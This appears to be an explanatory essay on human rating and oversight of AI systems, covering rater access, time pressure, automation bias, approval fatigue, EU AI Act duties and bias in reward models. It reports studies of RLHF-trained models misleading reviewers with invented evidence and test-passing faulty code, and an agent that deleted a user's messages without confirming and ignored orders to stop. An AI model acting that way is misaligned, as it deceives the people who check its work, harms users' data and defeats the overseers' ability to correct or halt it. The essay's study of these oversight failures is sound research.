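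Translating the instructions and buttons is an accommodation, but translating the responses is riskier because a translator may repair a clumsy sentence or introduce a new mistake. A layout with fewer controls saves time without changing the question, as long as it keeps everything the rater is supposed to judge.

### An error or a fact about users

University of Chicago's *All research* describes a principle from decision theory called invariance: different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same preferences. By this standard, if people prefer A when they read two responses and B when they hear them, something has gone wrong. But a response that a person can skim is not quite the same product as one that they have to sit through. The three largest reversals that Broukhim and colleagues found show how the answer can vary:

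| Request | Difference between the responses | Readers' average scores | Listeners' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interesting fact about fish | A gave three facts, B gave one | A 82, B 48 | A 58, B 91 |
| Something lighter to watch | B ended with a stray, invented dialogue | A 66, B 68 | A 75, B 34 |
| A six-month wrestling story | B told a richer story but broke off partway, with the champion crowned after three months | A 73, B 45 | A 73, B 90 |

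The researchers picked these cases because they were extreme, so chance probably exaggerated the differences. Still, neither group seems mistaken in the fish example. Readers liked the thoroughness, while a listener complained that the user had asked for only one fact. The listeners' dislike of the stray dialogue also reflects a real problem with the product, because a blind user would have to listen to it or find a way to skip it.

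The listeners' preference for B in the wrestling story looks more like an error. The request was for six months, but B's champion wins after three, and Broukhim and colleagues suggest that this is harder to check across 72 seconds of narration than on a page. An employer could test this by telling both groups about the mismatch and asking them to vote again. If the listeners switch to A, they had missed something that mattered to them, and if they still prefer B, they care more about the story than the timing.

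Factual mistakes are simpler, since a wrong dose of medicine is wrong whether raters hear it or read it. An employer could have someone check the facts separately, with as much time and as many replays as they need, and leave raters to judge how useful and pleasant the response is.

For matters of taste, whether readers or listeners are the better guide depends on how people will use the model. The original PRISM users read the responses to their own prompts, and the readers' average scores were within half a point of theirs. The listeners' scores were about seven points higher. Readers may therefore be a better guide to how sighted users will rate a text chatbot, at least on average.

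But text does not suit everyone equally well. Wood and Moxley (2018) combined 22 studies in *Does Use of Text-to-Speech and Related Read-Aloud Tools Improve Reading Comprehension* and found that hearing text improved comprehension for people with reading disabilities by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. A dyslexic rater may understand a response better by ear, and some users of a text chatbot will hear it through a screen reader. A company that trained its voice assistant on listeners' votes and its chatbot only on readers' votes would still ignore the chatbot users who listen.

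## Checking AI work under time pressure

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a command line. People provide human oversight when they check, approve or correct its work. Readers and listeners can reasonably prefer different chatbot responses, but they should agree on whether an agent may delete the only copy of a user's accounts.

Oversight questions often have a right answer, so researchers can count the mistakes that hurry causes, which is much harder with preferences. But each mistake in oversight can matter more. If nine raters each have an independent 70% chance of picking the better response, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. A lone reviewer with a 70% chance of spotting a dangerous action has no other reviewers to outvote a mistake, and later good decisions won't restore files that the action deleted.

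### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model on human feedback makes its mistakes harder to catch. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

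The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output, known as the false positive rate.

| Task and source of the reward | Time allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for this task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model built from general preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

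The rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and 18.3 in the programming one, while the models got hardly any more answers right. After training, the reading models defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. The programming models wrote programs that were harder to read, and faulty programs could still pass the few tests the students wrote.

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time allowed, so their study cannot show how much of the increase in mistakes after training was due to hurry. The limit was tight for the readers, who used all three minutes with both models. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. But more time might have reduced mistakes equally before and after training, leaving the increase unchanged. Giving similar people either three or 20 minutes with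 the same outputs would show how much the time limit contributed.

The claim that ordinary training makes models misleading is also in dispute. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reported major bugs in the code. In the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could not check answers against it. The model in training was given only the opening, which almost nine times out of ten lacked the information needed to answer, so it could learn to sound right but could hardly learn to be right. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

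They corrected and reran one experiment, the reading task with general preferences, using full passages and a newer model that was told to reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed at about 50%. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

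Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would catch more of the corrected model's mistakes. They also did not rerun the experiment behind the 24.1-point figure, even though that experiment's reward model also lacked the passage.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They added that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that they had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so. By this account, the experiment assumed time pressure instead of testing it. The assumption is also rather extreme, because a hurried person can check part of a passage, while this reward model was given none of it. People with three minutes still accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers, but that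 result is much weaker evidence that normal training would produce such answers.

### Relying on a machine's advice

In many jobs, reviewers must accept or overrule a machine's recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept such recommendations despite evidence against them, can be strong even without time pressure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

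These figures come from a simulated system that was right on the first ten cases, to win the radiologists' trust, and then wrong on 12 of the next 40. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. It suggests that crowdworkers in other studies had no incentive to check the advice, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the radiologists showed bias and were also doing familiar work.

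Two recent experiments also varied how much time people had. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimates on screen. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

The researchers counted how often people given a wrong AI estimate switched from the right side of a clinically important 25% threshold to the wrong side. These switches occurred in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. The average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without, so time pressure may have made harmful switches worse, though it did not make them more common. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be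 due to chance, because there were so few cases. Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because people's estimates vary when they repeat a task and no group repeated it unaided.

Participants did lean on the advice more when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues measured this as:

reliance = distance moved from one's first estimate / (that distance + distance still remaining to the AI's estimate)

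If a pathologist first said 20%, the AI said 40% and the pathologist settled on 30%, reliance would be 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. On a 20-point gap, that increase would move the pathologist's final estimate about one point closer to the AI's, which seems too little to explain an eight-point rise in error.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found a similar pattern. They showed 129 people pairs of face photos for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair was the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their answer. They changed 17.7% of their answers after viewing a pair for two seconds and 14.8% after ten.

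When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced people's accuracy by 44% in the two-second condition and 31% in the ten-second one. This difference was not statistically significant, but each person saw only two system errors per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People switched to a wrong verdict 33% of the time when their first answer had been a guess, and 6.7% of the time when they had felt sure.

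Relying more on a good system under pressure is sensible, and in both experiments advice improved people's overall accuracy. But the person is supposed to catch what the system misses. With the system's help, Hua and colleagues' participants were right 78.9% of the time. They made about 21 errors per 100 pairs, while the system alone would have made eight. A human check of this kind makes decisions worse unless the person knows something that the system doesn't.

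Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can make them less accurate when the AI is right. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading advice cut accuracy by 17 percentage points in an art task and by seven in a dermatology task. In the art task, the people who did best against bad advice tended to do worse when the advice was good. More time may not stop reviewers from following wrong advice either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deliberated for longer but tended to defer more to wrong AI advice.

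### Approving one action after another

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) found in interviews with 17 developers that they oversee agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Many tools also ask for permission before individual actions. These requests usually have no timer, but a developer who wants to finish the job may have to answer hundreds of them. The resulting loss of attention is called approval fatigue.

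The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

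Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose, and those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. These caveats probably don't fully explain such a low catch rate. Adding a second reviewer would be of limited help, because two such people checking each command independently would both still approve about 75% of the dangerous ones.

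Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This is weaker evidence of inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one request in 100 were dangerous. The approval rate doesn't show which requests people refuse, and that is what matters for judging whether they are paying attention.

Some developers admit to skipping checks on AI agents' work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. About 42% sometimes shortened or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they read nothing before testing it.

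Reducing the number of requests didn't work as a remedy in an experiment with people outside the software industry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each and approved 96 of the 238 out-of-scope actions they saw, or 40%. Some of these mistakes were mild. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read private messages.

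Another group first set rules for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and mostly chose "ask". They then faced about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-scope ones. Including the actions their rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of all out-of-scope actions went ahead. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, and nobody risked real money or messages. Still, the result suggests tiredness is not the only reason people approve actions they shouldn't.

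Extra time is of little use to reviewers who can't tell from an approval request what will happen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, with no preview of the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, people had approved commands without seeing what the commands would do to their files. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, some of them to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

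People can also spend their effort on the wrong checks. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly failing or silently flawed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), summarising what appears to be the same experiment, says people were confident while missing the silent flaws, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

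Several proposals try to focus people's attention on the decisions that matter most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes reviewing a plan before the agent starts and flagging actions that can't be undone. It also cites Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Reviewing plans looks promising, since users in Anthropic's data rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. However, a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

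If people review only some of an AI system's actions, the system has to pick the ones that need review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems with almost equal accuracy. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. An employer that chose between them on accuracy alone could therefore give its reviewers about a third more work.

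*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, adding steps that keep them engaged, and flagging low-quality approvals. To test whether approval works, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends inserting harmless but incorrect proposals, which the software blocks if a reviewer approves them. This measures missed errors directly, as Anthropic's experiment did. But if a reviewer's screen-reading software can't read the part of the screen that shows the error, the reviewer will be wrongly judged careless, as can also happen with attention checks for raters.

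### Whether every reviewer can see the evidence and step in

These experiments weren't designed to compare reviewers who use assistive technology with those who don't, so we have to infer the barriers from how the screens work and from research on crowdwork. A blind reviewer can't estimate tumour cells from an image, because the task requires sight, but can review a change to a text file if the tool presents it accessibly. Review tools commonly show deleted lines in red and new ones in green. A screen reader can announce "deleted" and "added" if the page's code also contains that information. Otherwise, the reviewer hears two versions of a line without knowing which one the agent is proposing.

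A reviewer also has to act in time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* separates the time a person takes to acknowledge an alert from the time they take to gain competent control. An inaccessible page can lengthen both. In an invented example, an agent sends a wrong invoice every two seconds. A screen-reader user who hears the alert at once and has a keyboard shortcut for stopping the agent might need four seconds, during which two invoices go out. If the alert appears silently, the same person, whose judgment is just as good, might not notice it for 30 seconds and might need another ten to find the stop button, by which time 20 invoices have gone out.

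An expired timer matters more when reviewers approve an AI's actions than when they rate its work, where the employer just loses one rating. If an approval request expires and the software treats silence as consent, the action goes ahead, and the slowest reviewers lose their power to refuse. Treating silence as refusal is much safer whenever the system can wait. Companies should test their alerts, stop buttons and timers with reviewers who use their own software and normal settings.

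### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. An ordinary coding assistant would usually not be included. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar control.

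Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies people remotely, such as by searching for a face in a crowd, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt, and the rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether a traveller matches a passport.

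The EU AI Act sets no minimum time for a review, but an employer that gave a trained reviewer ten seconds per decision would struggle to argue that the oversight was effective if the evidence took a minute to read. Developers of high-risk systems must also meet the EU's accessibility requirements, which gives disabled reviewers a stronger claim to a usable interface than a general appeal to good design would.

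These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. The duties may therefore bind a particular company later than the original date.

### When the system could wait

Some oversight has a real deadline, as in Kane's example of a pilot landing a plane. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop. She lost more messages with every second. Halting the agent was the only urgent task, and she could decide later which deletions were mistakes and whether to let it continue. An unnecessary stop usually does little harm if the system can pause safely, so it makes sense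 to let reviewers stop an agent on a suspicion and require more evidence before restarting it.

Most approvals have no such deadline, because nothing happens until the reviewer says yes. Whether an extra minute is worthwhile then depends on a simple comparison:

benefit of the extra minute = share of actions that are harmful × reduction in the chance of missing one × cost of the harm

Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful and would do $20,000 of damage. Suppose also that an extra minute of review cuts the chance of missing it from 86%, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers, to 50%, which is a guess. The extra minute would then prevent an average of $7.20 of damage per command (0.001 × 0.36 × $20,000) and cost $1 if the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. If a harmful command would do only $500 of damage, the benefit falls to 18 cents and the minute is not worth it. Extra time would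 also achieve less if the prompt doesn't show what the command does. But the calculation supports giving people longer on the few actions that could do serious damage, instead of a few seconds on everything.

Some deadlines come from the number of cases waiting rather than the urgency of any one case. Hua and colleagues cite reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. An officer who is unsure about a face can send that traveller to a colleague for a longer check without holding up the queue. Rosbach and colleagues point out that the pressure in hospitals usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. Removing a timer would do little for a pathologist who still has to finish the same number of slides by the evening.

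## When leaving people out changes what a model learns

Short timers, inaccessible forms and quality filters remove people from a pool of raters. Their absence biases the ratings only if they would have judged differently from those who remain.

### The size of the bias

Suppose a company wants to know how many people in its target population prefer response A, but some of them never get to vote. Then:

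included average − population average = excluded share × (included average − excluded average)

The left side is the company's error if it treats the people it included as the whole population. The formula holds because the population average is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size.

Suppose barriers exclude 15% of the population, and 55% of the included people prefer A but only 20% of the excluded people do. A's true support is 55% minus 5.25 points (15% of the 35-point gap between the groups), or 49.75%. Slightly more people prefer B, but most people in the company's data prefer A. A reward model trained on that data would learn a score difference of about +0.20 in A's favour instead of −0.01.

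Leaving people out often doesn't change which answer the majority prefers. If the excluded people also split 55 to 45, leaving them out makes no difference to the average, however many they are. If 70% of the included people prefer A, counting the excluded 15% from the example would lower A's support to 62.5%. The reward model trained without them would still favor A, but it would exaggerate A's lead, with a score difference of 0.85 instead of 0.51. Even if every excluded person preferred B, A would have 59.5% support. With 15% excluded, a majority above about 59% among the included people therefore remains a majority whatever the excluded people prefer.

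The Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* gives the same reason for measuring whom a US survey misses, namely that the results may be inaccurate if those people differ from the ones it reaches. The formula covers only people who are missing altogether. Raters who take part but hurry are a separate problem, because their votes count for less.

### Whether disabled people judge differently

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to rate social media comments. Of the 200 comments, 175 were ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people, and 25 were not. Each person rated up to ten comments for both toxicity and ableism, using a ten-point scale for each.

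| Raters | Toxicity, ableist comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Toxicity, other comments | Ableism, other comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.55 | 2.23 |
| Not disabled | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.44 | 2.25 |

The groups differed by about a point on the ableist comments and hardly at all on the others. If a company left out all disabled people, who make up about a sixth of the world's population, the formula gives an error of only 0.18 points in the average toxicity score of the ableist comments. But if the target population is the people these comments insult, the error is the full 1.06 points.

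The gap may be larger here than for ordinary text, because Phutane and colleagues found many of the comments by searching for posts that called out ableism. The study also recruited through Prolific, so it missed disabled people who can't use such platforms, as the surveys of crowdworkers did. Those people might judge the comments differently from the disabled people who took part.

Disabled people also disagree with each other. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) compared how disabled people in the United States and India rated comments for ableism on an 11-point scale. Americans gave 6.89 to a comment telling someone with ADHD not to be sad because they were a superhero. Indians gave it 2.40, and many found such remarks encouraging. Indians gave 8.13 to a comment asking whether the person's partner really loved them, while Americans gave it 0.67 because it could be said to anyone. Only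 three to five people rated each comment, so these figures are rough, but both gaps are several times larger than the average gap between disabled and non-disabled Americans. A company that recruited only American disabled raters would still misjudge what many disabled Indians find insulting.

Some researchers don't check whether their raters include disabled people. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) used three people from Prolific's general pool to judge which image in each of 63 pairs conveyed a more negative mood. If a sixth of the pool were disabled, the chance that none of the three was disabled would be 58%.

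### Age, culture and language

Age seems to matter only for some questions. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), people rated marketing ideas from AI models, and the models' rankings were broadly consistent across age groups from 25 to 64. Leaving out everyone in their fifties would have changed the rankings little. The youngest and oldest groups each supplied fewer than 200 ratings, too few to tell whether their rankings differed.

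Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did find an age difference. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. People aged 51 to 60 rated the responses 40.6% less helpful than the youngest group did, but age had no consistent effect on toxicity ratings. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than points on the scale.

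Researchers who study culture often seek out disagreement. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) recruited 4,309 people from eight world regions and prioritized comments that earlier raters had disagreed about. This makes cultural differences easier to find, but the results are a poor measure of how common those differences are. *D3CODE* (2024) sorted annotators into six groups by their moral values. One group endorsed every kind of value more strongly than the others did, and most of its members came from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries. But region was only a rough guide to values, since people from each region appeared in several groups.

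The effect of language is harder to isolate because people who speak different languages usually live in different places too. PRISM, the dataset of AI ratings used in several studies above, can't separate the two because all its participants spoke English. But they were born in 75 countries, and they rated 21 AI models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), one model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this is chance, since rankings also varied a good deal between random samples of 100 people.

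The same paper tests what happens when a small panel chooses one model for everybody. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the US population as a whole at least as well as the models representative panels chose. But non-white people were worse off, which a company that checked only the average would have missed.

### From different ratings to a different model

Ali and colleagues have the most direct evidence that the choice of raters changes the trained model. They trained seven AI models on ratings from one group and, separately, on an equal number of ratings from a contrasting group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 (about five percentage points) higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on white rather than Black participants' ratings raised the same score by 0.046. Training on women's rather than men's ratings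 lowered toxicity by 0.035.

These effects are small, and an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced the scores. Black and conservative participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than white and liberal participants had, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps generous raters distinguish less between good and bad responses, or perhaps the judge's scores reflect white liberals' idea of emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts may have shared that idea.

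How engineers handled disagreement among raters mattered more than which group did the rating. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings for each response cut it by 0.229, and using the majority verdict cut it by 0.158. Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed cut it by 0.039, partly because raters disagreed on 85% of responses, which left little data. An employer that discards disagreement as noise may therefore lose much of the benefit of recruiting varied raters.

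For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of PRISM's participants returned two years later to compare four versions of an AI model without knowing which was which. They chose the original's first response as their favourite 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a version trained on everyone's pooled ratings and 31.8% for a version also tailored to the individual, so most of the gain came from the pooled ratings. But the trained versions wrote longer responses, and adjusting for length removed much of the pooled version's advantage. The experiment also had no version trained on an equal amount of less varied data, so it doesn't show that diversity caused the improvement.

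Reward models also match some groups' opinions better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven public reward models with the answers of 60 groups in US opinion surveys. Some models matched people better overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The paper did not trace this pattern to the people whose ratings trained the models, so it may have other causes.

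Adding raters doesn't help if the responses they choose between are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both responses are secular, a religious rater can't show a preference for a faith-based answer by voting.

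Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English responses of 21 AI models matched only 41% of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses included one reflecting traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. For disabled users, the equivalent would be ensuring that at least one response addresses the practical barrier they asked about.

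### Whether reweighting can fill the gap

Survey researchers correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from groups that are too small in it:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

If a group makes up 15% of the population but 5% of the raters, each rater from that group gets a weight of 3, and every other rater gets about 0.89.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested reweighting on AI training data. They simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the other half to call a tweet offensive, then removed half of the first group's ratings. That group then supplied only a third of the remaining ratings, so they counted each of its ratings twice.

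Without reweighting, the model's predicted probabilities for offensive language drifted away from the share of people who called each tweet offensive. Reweighting brought them about as close to that share as the probabilities of a model trained on the full pool. Accuracy on yes-or-no labels hardly changed either way, so a company that tested only accuracy would have missed the problem. The probabilities matter for a reward model because its score differences reflect the share of votes. Reweighting was less successful for hate speech, which was rare in the data, except on the tweets that divided people most.

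Eckman and colleagues knew which group each simulated rater belonged to. A real employer would have to ask, and many people would rather not tell an employer about a disability.

Weighting cannot correct for the complete absence of a group, since the formula would divide by zero. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for survey weights, lists two assumptions behind the method. Everyone in the population must have some chance of being included, and among people with the same known traits, the chance of responding must not depend on what their answers would be.

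The second assumption is doubtful for inaccessible tasks. In the first example, 20% of a group that makes up 15% of the population preferred A. Suppose a third of this group gets through the form, perhaps those with the best equipment, and 40% of them prefer A, compared with 10% of those who don't get through. Weighting the successful third up to the full 15% gives A 52.75%. This is closer to the true figure of 49.75% than the unweighted 54.2%, but A still wins.

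Noisy answers cause a similar problem. Suppose everyone in the group votes, but a short timer makes half of their votes random. Then 35% of the group will appear to prefer A, when only 20% do, and A will get 52% of the overall vote. An employer who knew how many votes were random could correct for this, but finding out would require unhurried votes from the same people, and it would be simpler to lengthen the timer.

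### Whether AI judges inherit the gap

Companies that use AI judges may hope to avoid recruiting human raters. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 publicly available AI models as judges of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. The study compared the probabilities each model assigned to the ratings on a five-point scale with the distribution of ratings from different groups of people.

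The models matched white, college-educated raters most closely. Models trained to follow instructions matched white raters better than Black raters, by an average equivalent to moving about a fifth of the judge's probability one step on the scale. There was almost no such gap between men and women.

Telling these judges to answer as a Black annotator made their scores match Black annotators' ratings less closely. On offensiveness, Black annotators scored texts 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the judges' scores by 0.080. Asking for a woman's view raised the scores by 0.039, although women's ratings were almost exactly average. The judges' scores seem to reflect a stereotype of who takes offence. Elle likewise found no evidence that prompting could correct the leanings of reward models.

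The favoured groups differ between studies. Elle's reward models were closest to people with less formal education, while the AI judges favoured graduates. The studies used different models and questions, so a company can't assume it knows which group its own judge favours. The effect may also be slight. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared AI models with people on what counts as reasonable in law. It rarely found a strong match with one group on a particular question, but it did find small shifts in the same direction across many questions.

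The evidence on disability is mixed. Phutane and colleagues found that GPT-4, Gemini and Claude all rated ableist comments as less toxic than disabled people did, and that the models' scores did not differ significantly from those of non-disabled people. But the results depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked about ableism instead of toxicity, Claude gave higher scores than disabled people and GPT-4 gave similar ones. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled participants agreed with GPT-4o's notes on ableist language as often as with notes by trained disabled people, and preferred the AI's.

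American models may reflect the views of disabled Americans better than those of disabled people elsewhere. *Disability Across Cultures* found that four American models rated ableism higher than disabled Indians did, while models built for Indian languages mostly rated harm too low. Mentioning India in the prompt made no significant difference for most of the models.

A company could instead ask an AI model to imitate particular missing people. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, stated values and conversations, and asked it to rank the four AI models as that person would. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own rankings and ratings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. Averaged over everyone, the simulated preferences were almost identical to the real ones. Simulation therefore works better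 for average preferences, which the company already has, than for those of individuals.

### Who should count

How much exclusion matters depends on the target population, and choosing that population is partly a moral decision. Two invented examples show how the choice can change the result. In the first, a wheelchair user asks a chatbot how to prepare for a flight. Response A is short and says airport staff will help. Response B is long and covers the chair's battery, its dimensions and what to do if the airline damages it. In the second, a freelancer asks whether the whole cost of a home office is tax-deductible. Response A says yes, and response B correctly explains why most of it is not deductible.

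**Counting all users equally** includes everyone affected by a model's answers, and the company doesn't have to decide whose opinions are worth more. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) warns that more improvised methods may marginalise whole groups, but equal counting can do so too. If wheelchair users are 2% of all users, including every one of them moves the result by at most two percentage points, so people who will never need the advice could choose the short answer. In the tax case, the law determines whether the cost is deductible, whichever answer most users prefer.

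Counting everyone's judgments equally may not satisfy most people either. In PRISM's US sample, even the best model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among the four they saw. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) proves that, under fairly broad assumptions, no unique voting rule can align an AI model with everyone, and recommends building models for specific groups of users.

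The wheelchair user will be stranded if the advice is bad and knows from experience which details matter, so there is a strong reason to let wheelchair users choose between the two travel answers. But the people most affected may not be able to check the facts. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people evaluated AI descriptions of photos. Blind evaluators trusted one model's answers because they seldom expressed uncertainty. Sighted evaluators who could see the photos gave those answers low marks for containing false information.

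It is harder to say who is affected in the tax case. The freelancer wants the answer to be yes but may be fined for relying on that answer, and other taxpayers bear the lost revenue if many people do the same.

**Experts.** A tax lawyer can tell that response A is wrong, however many people like it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a University of Washington project, funded by OpenAI, that guides AI models with cases experts have evaluated, much as earlier decisions guide courts. But experts can agree with each other and still miss what other people notice. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), ratings from the general public varied widely even on images that the experts unanimously called safe or unsafe. An airline's battery specialist should check the rules for the flight, but an experienced wheelchair traveller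 is also an expert.

One option is to count the judgments of people who have had a fair chance to deliberate. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that preferences can be misinformed or adaptive, meaning that people have learned to want only what they expect to get. A wheelchair user used to poor service might accept the short answer until other travellers explain what they ask airlines for. Taxpayers who heard from a lawyer would probably stop preferring the wrong answer. But deliberation is slow, so it suits writing the rating guidelines better than judging thousands of pairs. Confident speakers may also sway a group without better arguments, and a meeting without captions or enough breaks would exclude some of the same people as the rating task.

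None of the four answers works for every question, but a company can use more than one. Once experts have checked the facts, wheelchair users could judge which accurate travel answer is more useful, and freelancers could judge which accurate tax answer is easier to follow. A wider vote or a deliberating panel is better suited to questions that affect other people, such as how far a chatbot should help with aggressive tax avoidance.

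This division makes access more important, because a barrier that hardly matters in a vote of all users can decide a vote among the people concerned. Suppose again that wheelchair users are 2% of users, and that a rating form shuts out half of them because they also have limited use of their hands. Of the wheelchair users who can use the form, 40% prefer the detailed travel answer, compared with 80% of those who can't. The missing people are only 1% of all users, so they can't change the result of a vote of all users by more than one point. But they are half of wheelchair users, so in a vote of that group the detailed answer gets 40% and loses, although 60% of wheelchair users prefer it.
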